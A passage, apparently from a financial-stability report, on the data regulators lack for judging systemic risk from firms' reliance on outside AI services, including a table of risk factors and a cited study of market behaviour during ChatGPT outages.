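| What each one affects | No field | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations rely on outside AI |
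| Chance of failure | Questions on testing and monitoring, for deployed high-impact uses | Reported incidents, supervisors' findings on faulty models |
| Ease of replacing a failed system | No field | Cost and performance of rival AI services |
| Chance of many failures at once | Supplier names, often missing | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier |

Most of these are still proposals. Even with incident reports, a regulator couldn't calculate a failure rate without a reliable count of AI services. The board found little evidence that authorities examine in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service. It also warns against relying on public data alone. The Census business survey, for instance, unevenly covers the largest financial institutions, whose failure would do the most damage.

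Regulators have the least data on whether AI makes financial firms act alike. If many traders use the same model, they might all sell at once. The board says no direct measure of how AI models interact in markets is available yet, and suggests counting how many firms use each widely used model instead. It also points to a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao that examined share trading during ChatGPT outages. The outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in how much returns varied and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This method detects dependence on AI without relying on disclosures, but it can't show which firms were using the chatbot or for what.
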